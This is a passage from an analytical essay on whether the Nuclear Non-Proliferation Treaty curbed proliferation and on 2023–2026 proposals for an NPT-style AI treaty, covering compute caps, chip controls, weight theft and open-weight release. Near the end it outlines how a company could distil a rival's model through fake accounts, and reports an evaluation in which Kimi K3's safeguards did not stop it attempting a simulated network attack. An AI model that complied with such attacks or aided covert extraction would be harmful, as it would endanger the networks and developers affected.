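Other countries may have joined for different reasons. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts scholars' explanations into national security, international pressure, global norms, the benefits of membership, and domestic politics. A government that joined under pressure might still have wanted the bomb and then been hindered by inspectors. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds the case of a new government that regrets its predecessor's decision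 to join but fears that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty would restrain both governments. Such cases are hard for researchers to identify because every government has reason to claim that it never wanted the bomb.

Researchers cannot run an experiment that assigns countries to the treaty at random, so they have tried to correct for the differences between countries that joined and countries that did not.

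### What the statistical studies found

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed 13 quantitative studies of the treaty and proliferation. Six found that treaty membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Their own study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), is the most serious attempt to deal with selection. As CSIS describes it, the unit of analysis was one country in one year, and the method was roughly this:

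1. Estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances.
2. Match years in which a country was a member with years in which a very similar country was not.
3. Compare how often the two groups pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a comparable member.

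Matching can account only for factors that researchers can measure. A government's private wish for a bomb affects both whether it joins the treaty and whether it builds the weapon, but governments hide that wish. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, though a smaller one could still have exaggerated the size of the effect.

The data are also limited. Nuclear weapons programmes are secret, so scholars disagree about when they began and ended. Only ten have ever produced a weapon, so reclassifying a few cases can change a study's result.

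The comparison could also understate the treaty's effect. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty, once in effect, may have changed the rules for members and non-members alike. If non-members also faced more careful exporters and a higher risk of penalties, comparing them with members would miss that part of the treaty's effect.

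The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, but a six-to-one difference is too large to dismiss. The other explanations of nuclear restraint help show how much of that restraint the treaty could have caused.

### American protection and pressure

Many of the countries best able to build a bomb were American allies. They had less need of one while the United States protected them, and they risked losing that protection if they built one. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that Washington went to extraordinary lengths to stop allies as well as enemies, using alliances, sanctions, treaties and sometimes preventive military action. Bell (2023) notes that many of these policies had little or no precedent in American foreign policy.

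West Germany already had American warheads on its soil and a voice in NATO's nuclear planning when it ratified the treaty. Taiwan is stronger evidence for Gavin's view, because it ratified the NPT in 1970 and worked towards a bomb anyway. The United States pressured Taiwan into giving up its reprocessing work in the 1970s and closing its main research reactor in 1988.

Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, thinks research on this pressure has done much to undermine the older view of the NPT as a grand bargain. The superpowers' collusion in the 1960s fits his view. But Gavin counts treaties among Washington's tools, so his evidence better supports the conclusion that the NPT had powerful backing than the conclusion that it was useless.

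Alliances also don't explain some important cases. Britain and France kept their own nuclear weapons despite American protection, while Sweden went without them even though it belonged to no alliance until it joined NATO in 2024. DW (2026) quotes SIPRI researcher Tytti Erasto as saying that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine and the two countries joined NATO. Both are still in the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states.

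### The threat of sanctions

Miller found that American sanctions stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way in only three of 22 cases. They failed against Pakistan in the 1970s and have failed against North Korea since 2002.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions worked mainly by deterring governments from starting weapons programs. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Governments that relied heavily on American trade, aid or troops could see that they risked losing that support if they sought a bomb, so they did not start. Only isolated governments with less to lose went ahead, and sanctions then failed against them. In his review of the paper, Fuhrmann compares this to speeding fines, which work mostly by deterring drivers from speeding at all.

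Miller tested the idea on countries around the world between 1950 and 2000. He found that dependence on the United States discouraged weapons programmes after the threat became credible, and this held whether or not his model included NPT membership. This suggests the threat mattered independently of membership.

It is harder to separate the effect of the threat Miller describes from other events of the 1970s. Julia Macdonald, in a review included in Saunders and colleagues, points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was restricting supplies at the same time. Miller dates the change to 1976, only six years after the NPT took effect. Fuhrmann thinks some of what Miller attributes to American law may be due to the treaty, which also made penalties easier to justify.

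Andrew Coe, another reviewer, doubts Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. France and Pakistan expected American rewards whether or not they gave up their programmes, so the offers gave them no reason to stop. Coe thinks a conditional offer might have worked better.

### Badly managed weapons projects

Some countries tried to build a bomb and could not. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2013) examined 17 projects in which top leaders had clearly ordered a weapon. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten since then have succeeded, and those took about seventeen years. A review of the book from the scholarly forum ISSF points out that most people would have expected the opposite, since the science had become easier to find.

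Hymans blames management for the poor record of later nuclear weapons projects. In early projects, scientists and engineers mostly controlled their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. In many later ones, rulers interfered, demanded loyalty and set their experts against one another. China succeeded in nine years because General Nie Rongzhen protected its scientists from Mao's politics. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched.

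The answer can depend heavily on how one interprets a single case, such as Iraq. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* says Iraq may have been less than a year from a nuclear test in 1991, with a complete design and about 36 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. Hymans thinks it was nowhere near one. Much of the disagreement is probably about the French and Soviet reactor fuel that Iraq meant to use in its 1990 crash plan. Hymans says the plan ran into technical problems and made almost no progress.

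Hymans gives the NPT little credit for the slowdown, because inspections and export controls were weak until the 1990s and projects were already failing before then. This is a good argument against crediting inspectors with Iraq's failures, but it explains only why countries that tried to build the bomb failed. Sweden, Japan and West Germany never made the kind of all-out attempt he counts. Hymans attributes their restraint to most leaders not wanting the bomb, which he considers useless for almost any military purpose.

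### Leaders and the world economy

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) explains states' nuclear choices through domestic politics. Comparing East Asia with the Middle East, she argues that leaders who stay in power by delivering growth through trade and foreign investment have strong reasons to avoid a nuclear programme. A programme would frighten investors, invite sanctions and strengthen the military at the expense of their own supporters. Leaders who depend on nationalism, state industries and protection from foreign competition have less to lose and may gain prestige.

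Solingen's best evidence is the difference between East Asia and the Middle East. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all faced nuclear-armed or hostile neighbours and had the industry to build nuclear weapons, but ended up without them. Iraq and Libya had weaker industries and tried to build them anyway. Miller's finding that only inward-looking regimes have pursued the bomb since the late 1970s also supports Solingen. Their explanations are hard to tell apart because trading countries are both more open and easier to punish.

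Her theory explains the timing less well. South Korea and Taiwan were already growing rapidly through exports when they began working towards a bomb, and India tested weapons in 1998 while it was opening its economy. Trade had not kept South Korea and Taiwan from starting, though it gave them a good reason to stop once the United States threatened them.

### South Korea in the 1970s

South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions in the country, about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee, who faced a hostile North Korea and doubted that the remaining Americans would stay, ordered secret work on nuclear weapons. His government negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant and with Canada for a power reactor.

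After India's test, Canada wanted South Korea to ratify the NPT before it would sell Park's government the reactor. South Korea ratified in April 1975.

After ratifying the treaty, South Korea still wanted the French reprocessing plant, which the treaty allowed under safeguards. The United States therefore demanded more than the treaty required, warning that going ahead would endanger American loans and nuclear cooperation, and eventually the whole security relationship. South Korea depended on the United States for troops, export markets and much of its nuclear power programme, and it cancelled the plant in January 1976.

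Miller's argument explains why South Korea started at all, since Park began before the American laws of the late 1970s and had less reason to expect such a severe response. Doubts about the alliance encouraged the programme, but fear of losing the alliance helped to end the French deal. Interest in a bomb revived in Seoul when President Carter announced plans in 1977 to withdraw the remaining American ground troops. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

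The treaty mattered less than the alliance, but it still contributed. Canada could make ratification a condition of the sale. The treaty also weakened Park's case for the plant, because after ratifying he could not admit his main reason for wanting it.

Inspections later became more useful. In 2004, after accepting the Additional Protocol, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000. The IAEA found no sign that the experiments had continued, and its board expressed concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council.

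### What the treaty added

The NPT probably made the most difference to countries like South Korea that were interested in the bomb but not determined to get it no matter what. Nobody knows how many such countries there were. There were probably fewer than the difference between Kennedy's forecast and today's nine nuclear states, because much of that difference came from assuming that countries able to build the bomb intended to do so.

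For those countries the treaty set a common standard. The United States could ask West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea for the same promise their neighbours were making, and each government had some assurance that the others would not build a bomb first. The standard was useful even where countries joined or refused according to what they already intended. Kaplow (2015) argues that other governments can infer something about a country's intentions from its membership of several such agreements taken together. A refusal to join also helped exporters and intelligence agencies decide whom to watch.

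Inspections made cheating riskier. They exposed North Korea's false declaration and much of Iran's hidden work, although they missed Iraq's programme and a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. They also helped countries prove they had stopped seeking nuclear weapons. CSIS cites Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003 and let the IAEA confirm it. Without an accepted inspectorate, Libya's rivals would have had to rely on its word or on American intelligence.

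The treaty also gave governments a legal ground for pressure. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, Robert Einhorn, a former American official, credits the treaty with the threat of sanctions as well as export controls, inspections and the norm against proliferation. The United States could have threatened Iran or North Korea without the NPT, and it has often acted alone, but it also needed other countries to stop trading with them. That was easier to ask for when both had broken a promise that nearly every government had made.

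## 2023–2026: Proposals for an AI treaty on the nonproliferation model

In mid-2023 academics, companies, governments and public figures began calling for an "IAEA for AI". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea, as did three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wanted international oversight of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task). Such appeals continued into 2026. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, cite nuclear weapons as a global risk that the world has governed before.

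Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University reviews the debate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and writes that the early supporters had no detailed plan. Critics objected that governments did not agree on the danger, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA had failed. Belfield rejects the last objection because most assessments credit the agency with building agreement on safeguards and catching violations.

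The nuclear model relied on a treaty as well as an agency. Before the NPT, the IAEA could inspect only what governments had agreed to put under safeguards, and an AI agency without a treaty would have the same problem. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early proposal for an AI treaty, called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the NPT and the treaty banning chemical weapons.

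### What the research on the nuclear analogy found

Hatz's review found 43 works on the subject by searching academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and reports in English. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. They fell into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries.

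Proposals often used the IAEA as a model, but most studies that discussed it stressed its limits. Many writers favored controls on chips, similar to those on fissile material. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and it makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously.

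Hatz's sample is probably biased in favor of the nuclear comparison. She left out works that discussed it without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and people who think the comparison is useless have little reason to study nuclear history at length. Her review is a good guide to what researchers have proposed, but it does not test whether the proposals would work.

### NPT+

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a design called NPT+. A small club of states would keep the most powerful AI to themselves and agree on norms for using it. Other states would go without the technology and receive economic compensation. This could include access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer send requests to a model running on the developer's computers without receiving the model's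 weights.

Club members could build as many data centres as they liked, and no international inspectors would supervise them. Monitoring would focus on chips and other goods moving to countries outside the club. Emery‑Xu and colleagues deliberately exempted the leaders. They listed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that they could not replace with another. The ban on biological weapons is not a clear exception, because British analysts thought such weapons added almost nothing to the hydrogen bomb.

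Strong states give up less under nonproliferation because it protects their position. They also have less to fear from a state that cheats, since a tenth country with nuclear weapons would change the balance of power far less than the first did.

However, NPT+ does little about dangers the leaders themselves create. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it would be enough only if the incentive to take risks falls as AI improves. That happened with nuclear weapons, because a country that can already retaliate after an attack gains little from another warhead. If every better model brings a new advantage, club members will keep racing. Emery‑Xu and colleagues therefore think it is too soon to choose among NPT+, verified limits on everyone, and an international monopoly like the one Baruch proposed.

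They also give a reason to act early that doesn't depend on the number of leaders. A government that is unsure whether it will win a race may accept limits on everyone, including itself, but once it expects to win, it will prefer rules that only keep others out. Three American companies are in front, so the US government may already expect to win.

### Keeping chips and weights from outsiders

The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, has a narrower aim. Hatz describes it as keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors by securing chips, protecting model weights and preventing misuse by technical means. Because the paper is advice on American strategy rather than a draft treaty, it would not bind other countries or create an inspectorate. It also does not require offering anything to the rogue actors it targets. The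 strategy relies on deterrence between great powers as well, with each able to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence.

Belfield would use chips to build a wider system, with four institutions:

- National regulators would require companies to report their largest training runs in advance, and might eventually require permission.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that countries apply them, and promote access to AI.
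- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed the agency's checks.
- A partnership led by the United States would bring allied governments and companies together to carry out the largest training runs.

The agency would begin by comparing companies' published promises with what they did. It would then try remote monitoring that does not reveal what a chip is computing, and only later send inspectors to data centres. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. He notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

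The leverage in these proposals comes from the supply of AI chips. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country that loses its supply soon falls behind.

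The closest nuclear parallel to the Secure Chips Agreement is the rule in Article III that members may sell nuclear goods only under safeguards. A few suppliers could start the agreement without asking the buyers. But Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger at existing export controls, and fear of espionage. The NPT's founders, by contrast, included both main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. An agreement among American allies could restrain smaller countries but not China, which is closest to catching up. Meituan's use of Chinese chips to train its 2026 model also suggests that the leverage over China is shrinking. Belfield replies that the export controls exist anyway, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to get them relaxed.

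### The draft treaty against superintelligence

The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote the fifteen articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join later. In an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they said they were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

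The draft divides training runs by size:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, with American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is less than one-hundredth of the computing power used in the largest training runs of 2025. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for being cheap to train, used about four times the limit. The leaders would therefore have to stop such training too, though everyone could keep using existing models. Making the leaders stop is the greatest difference from the NPT, which let the nuclear powers keep building weapons.

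Limiting compute would not be enough on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the limit would no longer stop anyone from building it. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

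Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A technical body would track chips from the factory onwards, and members could demand inspections at short notice. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously. Each country could also use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other.

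Countries that joined would keep access to AI chips for permitted uses, such as medical diagnosis, while those that stayed out would lose it. Members could also impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, in an emergency or after other methods had failed, carry out cyber or military attacks on their facilities. The NPT does not authorize such attacks, and the attacks on Iran show how badly force can damage inspections.

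Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. MIRI suggests starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure channels between officials, warn each other of large training runs, and finally negotiate limits. The superpowers followed a similar order in the 1960s with the hotline, the test ban and the NPT. However, they had just been through the Cuban missile crisis, and MIRI can only suggest that a comparable scare might change minds about AI.

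Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. Beijing might not think the lead had been lost, because the United States would still have the better models it had trained before the ban. The draft could therefore meet the same suspicion as the Baruch Plan, although its ban would apply to both countries at the same time and each would have a veto.

### Deciding when the limits should end

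A ban on developing AI would also give up its benefits, so most proposals assume the ban will eventually end. Finke asks how governments would decide when to end it. He compared the exit terms of eight earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

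Finke assumes that NATO members and China agree to cap the compute used in training. He leaves the details of inspection to other proposals and offers outsiders no particular benefits, because he expects members to press them to join. His main concern is who decides when to raise the cap. Any simple test for raising it could be abused. For example, if members could relax the limits after a few years without serious AI incidents, somebody who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident.

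He proposes starting with the limits and working out the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe damage to society. If members could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

This would weaken the position of the limits' supporters after five years, because a government that wanted to escape the limits could refuse every proposal. South Africa's 1995 idea of making the NPT depend on repeated votes would have given that treaty's critics similar power.

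### The nuclear treaty translated article by article

Suppose that governments copied the NPT directly. They might restrict models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that Belfield uses, and call a country a leading state if a developer there had trained one before 1 January 2027. The main articles would then look like this:

| NPT article | AI version | How well it carries over |
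|---|---|---|
| I: non-transfer | Leading states do not give restricted weights, or control over them, to anyone, and stop their companies from doing so | Partly, because it would also ban publishing the weights |
| II: renunciation | Other states promise not to train or acquire restricted models | Well on paper, but it must also bind companies |
| III: inspection | Inspectors check large data centres in states without restricted models | Badly, because most of the chips are in leading states |
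| IV: shared benefits | All states may use AI and train smaller models, and those able to help do so | Partly, because useful and dangerous models are hard to separate |
| V: peaceful explosions | Leading states run restricted models for others at low cost | Well, through an API |
| VI: restraint by the leaders | Leading states negotiate in good faith on limits to their own models | Easily, with the same weakness as the original |
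| VIII: review and amendment | A conference every five years, with a veto for leading states over changes | Badly, because the technology changes too fast |
| IX: who belongs to which class | The 2027 date decides | No good counterpart |
| X: withdrawal | Three months' notice | Badly, because a state could leave with its chips and expertise |

A nuclear explosion is a single event that other countries can detect, so the NPT's negotiators could classify countries by whether they had set one off, without asking what weapons each held. Israel therefore counted as a state without the bomb, whatever it had secretly built. Outsiders can't detect the end of a training run in the same way. They can see a large data centre, but they usually depend on the developer to tell them what it trained there and how much compute it used. Test scores would be no better as a dividing line, because they rise gradually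 and depend on the test, as the Kimi model's fall in the Artificial Analysis ranking showed.

Where the treaty set its cutoff would also decide who had a reason to sign. The NPT's 1967 cutoff put China among the nuclear-weapon states. A threshold of 10^26 operations might put China among the states without restricted models if its developers had used less compute, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept that.

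The NPT also relies on the difference between a bomb and a reactor. When Australia asked where peaceful work ended, American officials could answer that it must not build parts useful only in a bomb. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent parts, since the skill it uses to find and repair weaknesses in one company's software also helps it attack someone else's. Banning a dangerous model therefore means banning a valuable product. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that countries will resist restrictions on chips that their economies need.

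An AI treaty modeled on Article I would revive the dispute over what "control" means. In NATO's nuclear sharing, the United States keeps custody of the warheads while its allies train to use them. Similarly, a developer that offers a model through an API keeps the weights but lets customers direct the model. Negotiators would have to decide whether this counts as a transfer of control. The superpowers handled their version of the problem by leaving NATO out of the treaty's text. Publishing the weights would clearly be a transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", so Chinese developers, many of whom release open-weight models, would have to change more than their American rivals.

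The NPT binds states, which are also the actors that build nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to reach companies through national law. Emery‑Xu and colleagues see an advantage in this, because governments often break treaties with little punishment, while even countries with no leading AI company of their own can fine a multinational billions of dollars. They also warn that governments may take over the technology once they see how powerful it is, which would remove the advantage.

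The NPT could exempt the nuclear powers from inspection because its inspectors were looking for new nuclear states. An AI inspectorate that exempted the leading countries would miss most of what it needed to check, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think that inspectors can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI, though this doesn't settle whether the leading governments would let them.

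MIRI's figures also show how quickly inspectors would have to notice a violation. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. If chips achieve half of that in practice, the time needed to reach MIRI's thresholds is roughly as follows:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Two weeks | Four years |
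| 100,000 H100s | Three and a half minutes | Five and a half hours |

A small cluster poses little threat, and annual inspections might be enough to catch a prohibited training run there. At a large data centre, a company could finish one within a day, so even the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting missing plutonium would be far too slow. MIRI therefore wants inspectors to have continuous access to the chips, and hopes that devices built into the chips will eventually do some of the monitoring.

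Reviews every five years would be too slow for rules of this kind. In MIRI's draft, review conferences take place every three years, but the technical body can revise thresholds between them unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. The body's director could make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days. This avoids the deadlock caused by the NPT's amendment rule but still leaves the final decision to the leaders.

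The two proposals that deal with withdrawal disagree about how much notice a country should give. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, and a departing country would have to help the others ensure that it could not go on to build superintelligence. This requirement is a direct response to North Korea, which kept its fuel rods and equipment when it left the NPT. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to complete. He wants a member to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty is catching up. (His comparison lists the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires only three.) A longer notice period protects the remaining members at the expense of the one leaving, so governments would have to decide which risk worries them more.

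### Would access to AI satisfy the countries left out?

Industrial countries valued Article IV of the NPT mainly for the right to build their own nuclear plants, including enrichment plants. The API access in NPT+ is closer to Article V's offer of peaceful nuclear explosions, which came to nothing because the technology was impractical. AI services already work and have paying customers, so API access would be worth much more, but somebody else would still control it.

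A supplier can switch off API access in moments, whereas a country that has built a reactor keeps it. This would make an AI treaty easier to enforce than the NPT, since a country that cheated could lose its benefits the same day. It also makes the benefits a weaker reason to sign, because a government asked to permanently give up an independent ability will want something that a foreign company or president cannot take away during a dispute.

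Belfield's plan is closer to Article IV because countries that pass the checks could buy chips and train models themselves. His agency would also help poorer countries with skills and computing equipment. He points to two ideas from a French government commission, a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. Article IV specifies no amount of funding, but €500 million is less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield thinks a single leading training project could require by 2030.

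Countries with no prospect of training a leading model would probably accept offers like these, just as countries that could not build a bomb had little to lose by approving the NPT. Emery‑Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that guaranteed benefits can persuade some weaker states to drop out of an AI race, but they see no way for NPT+ to avoid dividing the world into haves and have-nots.

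The difficult cases are countries with enough money or talent to compete. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their chip imports. France has Mistral, an AI company that has already lobbied European regulators to relax their rules, arguing that the rules would stop it from catching up. Unlike West Germany and Japan, these countries could refuse the treaty and download something nearly as good, as long as the best open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones. The offer of access would attract them only if the leaders, including China, stopped publishing weights at that level.

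Access to AI models also does nothing for a country's security, and security was India's main reason for refusing the NPT. A government that fears AI-assisted attacks on its power grid gains little protection from a subscription to a rival's model. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that security guarantees may have to accompany the economic benefits. MIRI's proposed promise about critical infrastructure could become such a guarantee if Washington and Beijing extended it to all other countries, but the superpowers never agreed on a comparable promise in the 1960s.

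All of these designs come from researchers in the United States and Europe. The NPT's articles on benefits and disarmament, by contrast, owe much to Mexico, which knew what states without the bomb wanted and pressed for it in the treaty's text. World leaders who spoke about AI at the UN in September 2026 called for capacity-building as well as for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed those calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, but said the situation required practical solutions. Capacity-building normally means helping a country develop its own skills and equipment, which goes well beyond giving it access to an API.

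## Why AI models are harder to contain than nuclear material

An AI treaty would have to control both the weights of trained models and the chips that train and run them. Chips resemble fissile material in several ways, but weights hardly do.

| Property | Fissile material | Model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does use consume it? | Yes | No | No, but chips go out of date |
| Cost of one more | Every 25 kg of uranium needs enriching again | Almost nothing | About $30,000 for an H100 in 2025 |
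| Ease of detection | Production needs special plants and leaves traces | A copy can sit on any disk | Large data centres are easy to see, small groups of chips are not |
| Civilian value | High in a few industries | High in almost every industry | High, because AI services run on them |
| Main owners | Governments and the companies they license | Developers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Mostly large American companies |

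A bomb uses up its uranium or plutonium, and a country that gives away 25 kilograms of either has 25 kilograms less. IAEA inspectors can therefore compare what entered a plant with what left it and what remains. This accounting doesn't work for model weights, because a developer still has the original after losing a copy. An inspector who finds the file in its proper place still doesn't know how many other copies exist.

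AI is also harder to contain because companies drive its development. Nuclear technology was largely in states' hands when governments laid the foundations of nuclear control in the 1950s. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Röhrlich, lists this difference among the popular arguments against comparing AI with nuclear technology. While no nuclear power depended on selling bombs for its income, AI companies need as many customers as they can get.

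### How long it takes to copy a model

The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, is exactly that size. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary in a data centre, could move it in about 13 minutes:

10^12 parameters × 1 byte × 8 bits per byte = 8 × 10^12 bits

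8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

A one-terabyte file of model weights would take a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second home connection, and it would also fit on a portable drive. A developer can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, copying the file would take about three months. But the limit has to leave room for the answers those computers send to customers, and it doesn't help once a copy is outside.

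A stolen AI model is ready to use. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The thief therefore skips the expensive training stage, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium.

### Theft

There is less public evidence of theft than of other ways AI spreads. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood called economic theft and espionage perennial methods and warned that China's security agencies could give them substantial help.

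Stolen weights would give a rival a working model, whereas trade secrets help it build its own. The owner might never notice that its weights had been stolen, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that this has not happened.

Theft of AI models probably matters less now than it would under a treaty. As long as anyone can download a good model a few months after the best ones appear, a spy agency gains only a little time by stealing one of the best. If governments stopped companies from publishing model weights, stealing them could become the quickest way to catch up.

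### Open-weight release

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

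- GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model for such work, reached step 11 on average.
- Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.
- The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test overstates what Kimi K3 could do to a well-run company. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards later or cut off a customer who misuses it, but a developer can do neither once people have downloaded its model.

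A ban on publishing AI models could prevent future releases but could not undo earlier ones. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Exporters of nuclear technology could correct a mistake more easily, because a reactor needs fuel and spare parts for decades and the supplier can stop sending them.

### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

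Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A company that wanted to distil a rival's model without permission could do it like this:

1. Open many accounts, or reach the model through other companies that resell access.
2. Send large numbers of questions that call for a particular skill, such as programming.
3. Save the answers.
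4. Train its own model to produce similar ones.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from, with about 3 percent of the compute used to train that model, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

American complaints have grown. In 2024, according to the legal website Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Early in 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The White House made a similar accusation in April.

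In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. They also said the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

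China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

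The commerce ministry is right that the technique is common, since companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But the ministry has not answered the American complaint, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of use.

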